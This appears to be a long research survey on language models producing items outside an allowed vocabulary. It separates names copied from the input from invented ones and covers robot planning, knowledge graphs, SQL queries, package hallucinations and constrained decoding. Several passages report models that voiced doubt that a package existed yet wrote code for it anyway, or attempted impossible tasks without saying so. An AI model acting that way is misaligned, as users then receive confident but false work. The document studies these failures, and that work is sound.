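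A word's presence in the instruction was not enough to make even small models include it in their output. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, models tended to add back the machine but not the soap, although the instruction named both. The researchers attribute this to how often laundry and washing machines occur together in training text.

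### Whether the model has lost the list

In VirtualHome, models used the instruction's name for an object instead of the scene list's name in only 7% to 37% of cases. A model that ignored the list would do so nearly always. (Some of the remaining objects may be missing from the goals.) One answer contains both the instruction's word "bucket" and the list's word "pail". For the instruction to leave the soap in the bucket and place the bucket next to the sink, the model returned NextTo(bucket, basin) and Inside(detergent, pail). It used the list's names for the soap, the sink and one mention of the bucket, so it can hardly have ignored the list. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that the model tends to vary its words for fluency, but copying explains the slip just as well, since "bucket" occurs twice in the instruction.

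The reasoning of the small distilled models supports the same conclusion. One wrote that the washing machine "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", and chose to include it. Written reasoning may not reflect what determines an answer, but this model evidently processed the list, since it identified a missing item.

Feedback gives better evidence because it changes the information available to the model. Chakraborty and colleagues asked three small models to revise their answers. After a general warning that the answer did not fit the scene, the rate for distractors remained between 46% and 65%. When the feedback named the absent objects, the rate fell to about 5% or less. With the wrong scene, the task was impossible as stated, but the models still attempted it. They kept 25% to 42% of the absent objects even after the feedback stated that the scene did not contain them,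 which forgetting cannot explain.

Answers that avoided absent objects were often wrong in another way. For five of the larger models in the wrong scene, only 17% to 74% of these answers were refusals or empty plans, which would have been correct. Many of the rest misused objects on the list. For example, one model that was asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom turned on the shower.

Some evidence from text extraction, mostly with older models, suggests that models lose track of the allowed list. *Extract, Define, Canonicalize* (2024) reports that two earlier extraction methods produced relations from outside the schema even when the prompt contained the full schema. Efeoglu and Paschke (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-based Relation Extraction*, observed the same with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, but they give no count. Their program also had to correct answers such as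 "founded" to the listed label, org:founded. A model that drops only the prefix has plainly seen the label, so this error looks more like imprecise matching to the list than losing track of it.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) found that relation extraction became significantly worse as the prompt listed more allowed relations. But its scores cover errors of every kind, and a longer list also offers more wrong relations to choose from, so the decline may not be due to more copying.

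Small models can also keep to the allowed list. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B labelled names in text as persons, places and so on, and never used a label from outside the list or a name from outside the text. Its most common error, 38.2% of the total, was choosing the wrong label from the list. It may have kept to the list because a sentence about a person seldom contains words that could be copied in place of the label "person", whereas a sentence about net cash can contain such words, for example "driven by".

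### A missing element or a missed label

Chakraborty and colleagues also give a case in which the object is allowed but its state is not. The instruction begins "Arrange chairs", and the list gives a chair four possible states: CLEAN, FREE, GRABBED and OCCUPIED. The model gave the chair the state ARRANGED. An exact search would not find that word in the instruction, but a comparison of word stems would match it to "Arrange" and count it as a copied item. The model could not have expressed this idea with any of the four allowed states.

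Another example looks similar, but here the model put an allowed element in the wrong slot. For an instruction to load dirty clothes into the washing machine, the model gave the clothes the state INSIDE. No such state exists, but the output format has a relation of that name, and inside(clothes, washing machine) would have expressed the goal. The item counts as invented because the word "inside" is not in the instruction.

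Checking whether any allowed element has the same meaning as an outside label shows whether the vocabulary lacked a suitable element or the model failed to use one. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) applies this check on a large scale to a system that uses labels to guide an object detector through pictures. The vocabulary allowed only the 80 categories of COCO, a standard image collection. In three runs, model judges sorted 771 outside labels into synonyms, more specific terms, and names for something else, such as a helmet or a shelf. On the simpler question of whether the label named the annotated object, they agreed fairly well with a human, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.80.

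The detector's results support the distinction. It located the annotated object 82% to 87% of the time when given synonyms and more specific terms, about as often as with COCO's own labels, but about 13% of the time when given names for something else. The comparison was partly circular, because the judges' classes and the detector's hits both depended on overlap with the annotated boxes. But the gap was almost as wide when two judges saw only the words.

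Developers of extraction systems often assume that only the label is wrong. *LEC-KG* (2026), which describes a system for building knowledge graphs about sustainable development, attributes relations from outside the schema to paraphrasing. The system calls the model a second time with the triple, the supporting text and the valid relations, and the model either picks the closest match or reports that none is suitable. If the model always had to pick a match, it would turn every relation missing from the schema into a false statement.

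Definitions can also help a model find the right label. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), adding descriptions of the entity and relation types to the prompt improved extraction, especially of relations. This suggests that the names alone did not make the labels' meanings clear enough, though the scores do not show how many of the earlier errors were labels from outside the allowed vocabulary.

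### Column names from the user's question

When a model writes a database query, the source text is the user's question and the allowed vocabulary is the schema (the list of tables and columns). The dataset *PRACTIQ* (2024) includes questions that the schema cannot answer. One asks for the carriers of some devices, but the nearest column holds only device names, such as Huawei and BlackBerry Storm 9530. A query that selected a column called `carrier` would contain an item copied from the question, while a query that selected `network_provider` would contain an invented item. The model should instead say that the database does not have this information.

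No database study seems to report copied and invented items separately. *Before Generation, Align it!* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the taxonomy on which much later work builds, but none of its six classes is for copied names. In one example, a model given a question about "blue-haired men" searched for the colour 'blue' and the gender 'M', where the database has 'Blue' and 'Male'. Both errors fall into the class "value misrepresentation", although only 'blue' appears in the question.

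Later studies group even more kinds of error together. Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026), in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, use one class for unknown tables, unknown columns, faulty abbreviations of table names, and real columns whose table the query leaves out. In *Spider 2.0* (2024), the class "wrong column" covers nonexistent columns as well as real ones that the query wrongly uses or omits. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) calls such errors fabricated references to the database's structure, which is misleading if the user supplied the name.

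A single error may not show whether the model copied the wrong name from the source. *SERL-SQL* (2026) gives an example in which a query uses the column name Date instead of CreationDate, though the condition is otherwise correct. The model may have copied "date" from the question, if the word appeared there, but it could equally have guessed a common column name.

The split would be easy to compute, because Moore and colleagues have published their models' queries and a program could search each question for the unknown names. Qu and colleagues also used REALISTIC, a variant of a well-known test set that removes obvious mentions of tables and columns from the questions. If unknown columns were rarer on REALISTIC than on the original set, copying would be the likely cause of the difference. Only accuracy is available so far, and GPT-4's was almost the same on the original set (74.0%) and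 on REALISTIC (73.4%).

Copying from the question is sometimes the best a model can do. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) includes a test in which the model saw 500 questions but no schema, and 488 of its queries failed to run. In a sample of 50 failures, 41 were due to tables or columns that did not exist, such as ORDERS_SUMMARY in a database whose table is called ORDERS. The 12 queries that did run succeeded because the question happened to name a table. (Showing the model the schema and checking queries against it are remedies for later.)

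### Copying and recall inside the model

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models copy words and pass on their meaning through partly separate processes. The researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some heads copy text token by token, and others transfer the meaning of whole words. Disabling the heads that transfer meaning made the models worse at translating and producing synonyms but left verbatim copying intact. When the researchers disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B and asked the model to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence.

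*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar separation in Qwen3-8B. The model had to repeat a person's name from a short prompt. When information from the name could no longer reach the surrounding words, almost half of the model's answers identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for Orwell.

An answer of "bucket" instead of "pail" could then mean that token copying prevailed over the route through meaning. This is conjecture, because neither study gave the model a list of permitted answers. The paraphrases also suggest that suppressing token copying would not be enough to make a model choose the allowed label. It might write "tub", which would be an invented item instead of a copied one.

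In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) compared copying with recall from training. They gave false statements, such as that a ridge in Antarctica is in the Americas, to three models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. They then pushed the models towards copying the statement or recalling what they had learned by adding a vector to their internal states. The push towards copying worked at a tenth of the strength needed for recall, from any of three positions in the prompt and with little harm to fluency. On one test set, however, the push towards recall restored up to 66% of the true answers in Gemma 2 2B, while the push towards copying produced the false answer in at most 34% of cases. The prompt also instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have favoured copying from the start.

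The balance may also vary by subject. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) reports that the attention heads involved have different effects in different areas of knowledge, and that this specialisation is stronger in larger models.

These experiments apply only partly to closed vocabularies. When the prompt contains the list, "pail" and "bucket" are both in the context, so the model can produce either word by copying from a different part of the prompt, without recalling anything from training. The experiments are more relevant when a model writes a query without seeing the schema, because it may then either copy a column name from the question or recall a different one from training.

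### Copying as a remedy in free text

For answers in ordinary prose, some researchers want models to copy more. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measure copying in two ways. If F is the set of fragments that an answer A shares with the text, and |f| is the length of a fragment in tokens, then

copy coverage = Σ |f| / |A|

copy density = Σ |f|² / |A|

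An answer of ten tokens with copied fragments of four and two tokens has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of 2. Density is higher when the copied words form long quotations than when they are scattered.

Six models answered 839 questions, and those that copied more from the source text made fewer statements that the text did not support. Six models are too few to show that copying was the reason. Long and colleagues therefore trained models to prefer answers with a high degree of copying, using only 365 examples. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts common knowledge, accuracy was 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. The largest gain was for a model on which the only competing methods were ones that needed no training. Where the correct answer was known, the researchers also added it to the preferred response and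 added wrong answers to other responses, so copying may not explain the whole gain.

The same measures score the net cash relations wrongly. If "driven" and "by" are one token each, driven_by has a coverage of 1, the highest possible, while the correct relation, has_value, has a coverage of 0. A free-text answer can take both its facts and its wording from the passage, but a structured answer should take only its facts from the passage and use the names on the allowed list.

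A general instruction to stay close to the text's wording could improve a triple's subject and object, which usually have to come from the text, but make its relation worse. Giving each slot its own instruction would be safer.

### When a copied item points to a gap in the list

A copied item is useful evidence that the vocabulary is incomplete if the text supports it, no allowed element has the same meaning, and the thing it names exists in the domain that the vocabulary describes.

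| Copied item | Allowed element with the same meaning | Exists in the domain | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| driven_by | None | Yes | Consider a new relation |
| ARRANGED | None | Yes | Consider a new state, if the robot can detect it |
| bucket | pail | Yes | Replace the word |
| washing machine, in a house without one | None | No | Reject the task |

The case is stronger if the item recurs in many documents and with more than one model. A single driven_by may be a mistake, but finding it in a third of annual reports suggests that companies regularly explain their figures in a way the ontology cannot record. In *LEC-KG*, the program discards every triple for which the second call finds no suitable relation. That is sensible for the database, but anyone who maintains the ontology should keep those triples, since they are the most likely to show what the ontology lacks.

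A good extraction can score poorly because it contains items outside the allowed vocabulary. *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema* (2024) reports that its system scored lower without a fixed schema, and attributes this to the model discovering a richer ontology, parts of which the test annotations did not cover. The induced ontologies for financial reports include such discoveries in the allowed vocabulary from the start.

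Not every gap is worth filling. Each new relation lengthens the list, and longer lists made extraction worse in the tests with up to 800 relations. A relation that merely rewords an existing one adds no meaning and gives the model another label to confuse. A new relation is also unnecessary if the maintainer doesn't want the information it would record. For example, a database that exists only to record amounts can leave out the reasons the annual report gives for them.

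## Failure rates across model sizes, and what the split shows about weaker models

Suppose a developer tests a small and a large model on the same ontology, and the small one uses far more relations that are not on the list. The split between copied and invented relations seems to indicate why. If most of the extra relations are copied from the text, like driven_by, the small model has probably stopped using the list. If most are invented, like financed_by, it is probably guessing.

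The diagnosis holds only if weaker models produce more items outside the allowed vocabulary, most of the increase is in one class, that class has one main cause, and that cause is what makes the model weak. "Weaker" can mean fewer parameters or lower accuracy on the task, and the evidence differs between the two.

### How close existing studies come to counting both

No published study seems to report copied and invented items separately for several models on the same task. A few come close, and they show what makes this comparison difficult.

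Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models sets of three trade secret cases. Each case was a list of factors, such as Agreed-not-to-disclose, drawn from a fixed set of 26. The model had to write an argument for the plaintiff, a reply for the defendant and a rebuttal. GPT-4.1 then extracted the factors that the argument attributed to each case. A factor counted as hallucinated if the case did not have it.

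The published rate divides these wrong factors by the number of true factors in the three cases, so a model that cites few factors has fewer chances to be wrong. Dividing by the number of factors the model cited corrects for this. The table gives both rates for the 30 sets in which the cases had enough in common for an ordinary argument. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Wrong factors per true factor | True factors cited | Wrong factors per factor cited |
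|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6% | 64.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.6% | 77.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6% | 69.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.1% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 8.6% | 72.6% | 10.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 8.3% | 61.4% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o-mini does slightly better than Llama 3 70B on the published rate but clearly worse per factor cited, because it left out more than half of the true factors. In both the Llama 3 and GPT-4o pairs, the smaller model makes more errors, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama retrained for reasoning does as badly as the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

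None of these figures separates copied from invented items. In the published example of an error, GPT-4o attributed the factor Knew-info-confidential to a precedent that lacked it. The factor is allowed, since it is on the list of 26, and Zhang and colleagues describe errors of this type as taking a factor from another case in the set. A factor that none of the three cases had, or one that was not on the list, would count the same.

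A program could check whether each wrong factor appears in either of the other two cases, but a match would be weak evidence that the model copied it. Each case has about 12 of the 26 factors, so if the lists were independent, a random factor would appear in at least one of the other two cases 1 − (14/26)² = 71% of the time.

Research on software packages is a better starting point, because a package name can be checked against a public registry. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for Python, JavaScript and Rust code. They call a non-existent package "induced" if the request asked for it by name and "natural" if the model came up with it. The request is the source text here, as the user's question is for a database query, so induced packages are copied items and most natural ones are invented.

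Induced hallucinations occurred at nearly twice the rate of natural ones. However, Krishna and colleagues do not break this down by model, and they warn that they made far fewer attempts to induce hallucinations. Their induced and natural classes also don't match copied and invented names exactly. For example, one request was to connect to ArangoDB, a database. If a model imported a non-existent package called arangodb, the hallucination would count as natural even though the name came from the request.

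*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) comes closest to counting both copied and invented items for each model. The study gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests, many of which named a package that does not exist, such as the Rust package serde_ultra. It also gave each model 91 solvable requests that differed from the impossible ones by a small edit, such as naming a real package. A model that uses serde_ultra has copied the name from the request. Solvable requests contain no false name to copy, so a non-existent package or function in the answer is usually the model's own invention.

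### Whether weaker models leave the set more often

In span extraction, the model must quote from the source text, so any item that isn't in the text is invented by definition, and the results cover a single known kind of error. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked 14 open models to quote the words that express emotion in a sentence. They converted each quotation to lowercase, removed the punctuation and searched for it in the sentence.

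On 200 single sentences, Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) had the highest rate of quotations that did not appear in the text, at 16.3%, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 15.2% and Llama 3.2 3B at 12.3%. A quotation in which the model corrected one word counts the same as one it made up entirely.

All three are small models, but the smallest of them has the lowest rate. Qwen3 1.7B is even smaller, and it was not among the worst on single sentences. The Qwen family had the lowest rates throughout, so training seems to matter at least as much as size. But on Sampath and colleagues' five-sentence passages, Qwen3 1.7B had a high rate too, so a small model may keep to the text on an easy task and fail to on a harder one.

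The package study has more direct evidence on size. Each model gave 455 answers per language, and Krishna and colleagues measured the share that contained at least one hallucinated package. This share correlated at −0.54 with the number of parameters. The reported p-value, 0.001, seems to treat the 33 combinations of model and language as independent, although there are only 11 models. Averaging each model's rates across the three languages gives a correlation of −0.67, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to −0.91. Larger models probably hallucinate fewer packages, but the strength of the relationship is very uncertain.

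The Llama 3.1 models complicate this. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated packages in 15.2% of its answers, less often than Llama 3.1 70B, which did so in 22.8%. The test also included two versions of Llama 3.1 70B that other companies had trained further. Dracarys had a rate of 12.8%, and Nemotron 1.8%. The rates of the three 70B models therefore span 21 percentage points, compared with a gap of 7.6 points between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

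Accuracy predicts the failure rate better than model size does, but how well depends heavily on the test used to measure accuracy. Among the ten models with published scores, the failure rate had a correlation of −0.79 with scores on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, but only −0.29 with scores on MBPP, another programming test.

#### Evidence that size does not matter

Some results seem to contradict any link with size. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models classify texts as "respectful" or "toxic". Any other answer, such as a repetition of the instruction, counted as a hallucination, so this is an outside rate. The models were run on 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaced a word with a newly coined one, and on existing hate speech tests, including HateCheck. The table shows how often a model failed to give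 an allowed label for at least one sentence of a pair, and how often it failed to give one on HateCheck.

| Model | Sentence pairs | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-Alpaca base | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| FLAN-Alpaca large | 33.5% | 0% |
| FLAN-Alpaca xl | 0% | 0% |
| mT0 small | 34.7% | 74.2% |
| mT0 base | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| mT0 large | 0% | 0.8% |
| mT0 xl | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 98.8% | 99.5% |

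In the FLAN-Alpaca family, the middle-sized model failed most often on the sentence pairs. But on HateCheck and three other tests, it gave an allowed label at least 99.98% of the time, and the smallest model did worst. The exception seems specific to one dataset. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that larger models are less prone to hallucinate.

DeepSeek LLM 7B is clearer evidence against size as the explanation. It failed almost every time, while much smaller models hardly ever did. The version the paper links to is a base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, and this explains the failures better than its size does.

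In their benchmark of 21 models, Singh and colleagues state that size does not predict the quality of structured output. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, got 79.8% of values right on text, while GPT-5 got 79.5%. Schematron-8B scored 75.4%, while GPT-OSS 20B scored 69.3%.

Neither comparison is strong. The gap between Phi-4 and GPT-5 is tiny, and GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting. Malformed output accounts for almost half of the points that GPT-OSS 20B lost, because a response that fails the schema scores zero. Only 85.8% of its responses passed, compared with 99.0% of Schematron's. Among responses that passed, GPT-OSS was ahead instead, with about 81% of values right compared with about 76% for Schematron, though GPT-OSS may have failed on the harder records.

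The full results show a clearer pattern than the pairs suggest. Among the 11 models whose size the paper gives, larger models tend to be more accurate on text, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, but there are large exceptions. The benchmark measures whether values are right, and a wrong value is not necessarily from outside the allowed vocabulary.

Plu and colleagues found that small open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, could outperform larger commercial ones at extracting triples. But the small models had trained on sentences annotated with the benchmark's ontologies, and the commercial models had not. The result shows that training can make up for size, but it doesn't show how size affects performance when models have the same training. The study also measured F1, which depends on missed triples and incorrect triples that stay within the ontology, as well as on items from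 outside it.

Smaller models tend to produce items outside the allowed vocabulary more often, particularly if they have had little relevant training, but a developer can't infer from a model's size how often it will do this.

### Whether the increase lies in one class

A high invented share in a weak model does not show that invented items account for its weakness. Among the made-up models A and C, 62.5% of C's outside items are invented, but invented items make up 77% of the increase from A to C. To find where an increase lies, an evaluator has to compare the rates:

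invented part of the increase = (invented rate of weak model − invented rate of strong model) / (outside rate of weak model − outside rate of strong model)

The results of Dasu and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. The middle column below shows how often models complied with requests for non-existent npm (JavaScript) and Rust packages, and the last column shows how often they hallucinated on solvable requests. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published rates for each model.

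| Model size | Used the false package name | Hallucinated on a solvable request |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 100% | 40 of 364 (11.0%) |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 90% | 18 of 728 (2.5%) |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 85% | 12 of 455 (2.6%) |
| The same without MiniMax-M3 (4 models) | about 94% | 4 of 364 (1.1%) |

The last row matters because one model, MiniMax-M3, distorts both columns. It reasons at length before answering and copied only half of the false names, while the other four large models copied nearly all of them. It also ran out of space before answering 8 of the 91 solvable requests, and the study counts most such blanks as hallucinations. Without MiniMax-M3, large models copied false names as readily as medium-sized ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, copied all 22.

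Copying hardly varies with model size here, because almost every model does it. But the hallucination rate on solvable requests is a tenth as high in the largest models as in the smallest. This suggests that the extra errors small models make in ordinary programming work are mostly invented items.

How far this holds depends on what users ask for. If a share q of requests name something that does not exist, k is the rate of copying on those requests and m is the rate of invention on the rest, then

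copied rate = q·k

invented rate = (1 − q)·m

Across all twelve categories of plausible but non-existent names, including build flags and protocols, the copying rate k fell from 88% in the smallest models to about 69% in the largest, excluding MiniMax-M3. The invention rate m fell from 11.0% to 1.1%. Invented items therefore account for most of the extra failures in smaller models unless q, the share of requests that name a non-existent package, is above about one third. Developers probably name one much less often than that.

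This is only an estimate, since the two rates come from different requests. About 73% of the hallucinations on solvable requests were code that installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The rest included false claims in comments and answers with no code. Some of the non-existent things were functions in real packages, such as a made-up signing function in jose, so the vocabulary here includes functions as well as packages.

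In the robot planning tests, by contrast, small models often copied an irrelevant object from the instruction, while the best models almost never did. When instructions contained such distractors, copied items made up much of the extra hallucinations in small models. Which type of error increases in weaker models, invented or copied, depends on the task, so a result from one task can't be generalized to weak models as a whole.

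Dasu and colleagues report the most striking improvement outside both classes, on theoretically impossible requests such as counting the distinct elements of a stream in a fixed amount of memory. The hallucination rate on these requests fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. But 80% of the hallucinations were code that would run and use only real functions, with a false claim about what it does, so a check against a registry would not detect them.

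#### Two models that differ mainly in size

Comparing models from the same family best isolates the effect of size. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, share a training recipe, and both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger model's rate was 26% on theoretical impossibilities, against 30% for the smaller one, and 80% on non-existent names, against 79%. On solvable requests, the larger model hallucinated once in 91 answers and the smaller one not at all.

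Two details weaken this apparently strong evidence that model size makes no difference to copying. Both models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller, so they are closer in size than their names suggest. The smaller model also ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits, while the larger ran at full precision. Compression would be expected to hurt the smaller model, if anything, which makes the lack of a difference more surprising.

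The Qwen2.5-Coder pair gives a different result. The model with 7 billion parameters hallucinated on 69% of the impossible requests and the one with 32 billion on 37%, so size appears to help in this family but not in the other. Across the whole study, the four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the apparent effect of size may partly come from two years of progress in training.

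### Whether a class has one main cause

Dasu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between models' hallucination rates on impossible requests and on solvable ones, or 0.82 without MiniMax-M3. They interpret this as a sign of a general disposition to fabricate. If that is right, copied and invented items partly share a cause, and the split between them would not separate two weaknesses. But the correlation could also arise because older and smaller models do worse at almost everything.

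Copied package names show that one class can contain different failures. Models copied the name only 14% of the time when the request misspelled a real package, but 94% of the time when it contained a well-formed npm name that nobody had ever published. The two rates should be similar if models simply copy whatever name is in the request. Evidently, models correct a misspelling when they recognize the real package, and copy a false name when they can't tell that the package doesn't exist.

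Copying of this type results from a gap in the model's knowledge of the registry, which is also the usual explanation for invented items. In the net cash example, the prompt lists the permitted relations, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why a model answers driven_by. The two copied items belong to the same class, but they need different remedies. Showing the model the list helps with package names but would do little for driven_by.

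Knowledge is not the whole explanation for package names either. In 19% of all hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. Among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, the proportion was 29%, and among the two oldest it was 4%. The weakest models seldom showed any doubt, while the stronger ones more often had doubts and did not act on them. (These proportions cover theoretical impossibilities as well as names, and the judge agreed with a human on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases they compared.)

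The same copied name can have a different cause in a weak model than in a strong one. An evaluator who compared only the models' rates of copied items would miss the difference.

The mix of invented and copied names also depends on the vocabulary. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, where few requests contained false names, JavaScript had the lowest average rate of hallucinated packages, 14.7%, compared with 23.1% for Python. When false names were planted in the requests, the order reversed, and models used 94% of the JavaScript names but 63% of the Python ones. Krishna and colleagues suggest that registry size matters. JavaScript's npm registry has almost 3.4 million packages and Python's has about 600,000, so a name that a model makes up for JavaScript is more likely to exist by chance.

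The same difference could explain the copying. npm has millions of packages, too many for a model to know, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that a package doesn't exist. This explanation is untested, and the two studies used different models and requests. If it is right, almost any model would have a higher copied share in JavaScript than in Python, whatever its weaknesses.

The wording of a request has a similar effect. Models hallucinated on 64% of the impossible requests that asked for an example for internal documentation, but on only 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. Two models tested on different requests could easily differ in their copied and invented rates because of the requests alone.

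Instructions about the output format can also change the mix of errors. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared five prompting strategies on 22 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that strategy mattered more than size. The right strategy made small models produce valid structures, but it also increased the number of wrong values. If a model's errors change with the prompt, its error profile describes the model and prompt together.

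A single answer can contain both copied and invented items. When asked to use dotenv-vault-lite, a non-existent npm package, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied the name and made up configuration options for it. An evaluator who counts only package names would record one copied item, but counting options adds several invented ones. Stronger models write more detailed documentation for false packages, so counting every detail could make them appear to invent more than weaker models.

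### Whether the cause would explain the weakness

Even if all of a weak model's outside items had one cause, removing it might not make the model much better. On the emotion benchmark's single sentences, Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 of 0.19, and Qwen3 32B, the best model, had 0.67. About 12% of the Llama model's quotations did not appear in the text. If all of these had scored zero, replacing them with perfect quotations would raise F1 by roughly 0.12, to about 0.31, which would leave most of the gap between the two models.

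Accuracy and invention also varied independently. Llama 3.1 8B invented more of its quotations than Llama 3.2 3B, 15.2% against 12.3%, but its F1 was more than twice as high, at 0.49. When Sampath and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, Qwen3 1.7B's F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.31, but the instruction had little effect on hallucination. Presumably the model more often chose the wrong words from the sentence, or the wrong number of quotations.

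Qwen3 1.7B, before that instruction, also did better than two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.44 and 0.43. The small models had the highest rates of invention, so invention does not explain the large models' weak results. In a related test, where models had to mark the emotional words in the full text, the large Llamas often marked just one obvious word, such as "disgust", instead of the whole expression. A single word from the text is a permitted answer, so this error would not appear in either the copied rate or the invented rate.

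In the legal test, GPT-4o-mini differed from GPT-4o mainly in how many factors it omitted. On ordinary arguments, the smaller model left out 58% of the true factors and the larger one 15%, while both made few wrong attributions by comparison. The SNOMED CT models produced non-existent codes at similar rates but differed widely in accuracy. A study that counted only outside items would miss most of the difference between these models.

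The split can still explain part of a model's weakness, but the evaluator has to show how large that part is, for example by replacing the items outside the allowed vocabulary with correct ones and scoring the output again. If accuracy hardly changes, whatever caused those items is not the main reason for the model's poor performance.

### A comparison that could test the diagnosis

A direct test needs at least two models from one family, trained the same way and run at the same numerical precision on the same prompts. It should report N, c, i and recall for each model. It also needs enough items to estimate the rates precisely. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, a 1% rate on solvable requests is a single answer, and the 95% interval for MiniMax-M3's 11 false names out of 22 runs from 31% to 69%.

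To get from a class to a cause, the evaluator has to change the suspected cause and see whether the gap between the models shrinks. For example, if small models copy because they lose track of long lists, a shorter list should help them more than it helps large ones:

effect = (small model, long list − small model, short list) − (large model, long list − large model, short list)

Each term is a copied rate. Suppose the small model copies 8% of its items with the long list and 4% with the short one, while the large model copies 2% with both. The effect is then 4 percentage points. Detecting it with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 740 items in each of the four conditions, or more if errors cluster. This is feasible because Plu and colleagues' revised benchmark has 14,882 triples.

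The short list must still contain every relation that the sentences need, because missing relations would themselves cause copying. A separate experiment could vary training. In one configuration, Plu and colleagues trained models on all the ontologies except one and tested them on the one left out. Counting copied and invented relations in those tests would show whether a small model had learned to keep to any list it receives or had only memorized the lists it trained on.

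If shortening the list lowers the copied rate by the same amount in both models, then long lists cause copying but do not explain why the small model copies more.

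## What happens when outside items are blocked or repaired

A shorter list may make outside items rarer. To eliminate them, a developer has to block them while the model writes or repair them afterwards, and either choice changes which errors remain.

### How a mask works

Constrained decoding puts a filter between the model and its output. Before the model starts, a program works out every sequence of tokens that spells an allowed item. It then repeats the same steps for each token:

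1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its stock.
2. The program finds the tokens that can follow the text so far and still lead to an allowed item.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks the next token from the rescaled probabilities.

When a filter blocks outside items, the model can't complete a string outside the vocabulary, so the outside rate is zero by construction, provided the answer doesn't break off early. The filter can also add little delay. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two programs that apply such filters. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%, while Outlines needed 2 to 5 seconds on average.

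But the mask does not make the choice correct. Suppose a user tells a robot to put the clothes in the basket. The list of objects contains "basin" and "hamper", which is this house's name for the laundry basket. The probabilities below are made up.

| Answer | First token | Second token | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basket (outside item) | bas, 80% | ket, 99% | 79.2% | 0% |
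| basin (allowed, wrong) | bas, 80% | in, 1% | 0.8% | 84.2% |
| hamper (allowed, right) | ham, 15% | per, 100% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Anything else | 5% | – | 5.0% | 0% |

The mask acts on one token at a time. It allows "bas" because "basin" begins with it, then blocks "ket", which leaves "in" as the only possible continuation, so the robot puts the clothes in the basin. The model had given that answer a probability of less than 1%. If the program had compared whole items instead, it would have chosen "hamper", with 95%.

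Sometimes no allowed item is right. Neither permitted relation can replace driven_by, so a mask that requires a relation will produce a false triple. With medical codes, a mask built from the official release would turn a made-up number into the real code of some other concept, an error that is harder to detect.

### A proof that blocking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask can't make a correct, allowed answer less likely. For an allowed item v,

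P(v with mask) = P(v without mask) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where Z_t is the share of probability on permitted tokens at step t, along the path that spells v. No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of v stays the same or rises. For hamper it is 15% / 0.95, or 15.8%. For basin it is 0.8% / (0.95 × 0.01), or 84.2%.

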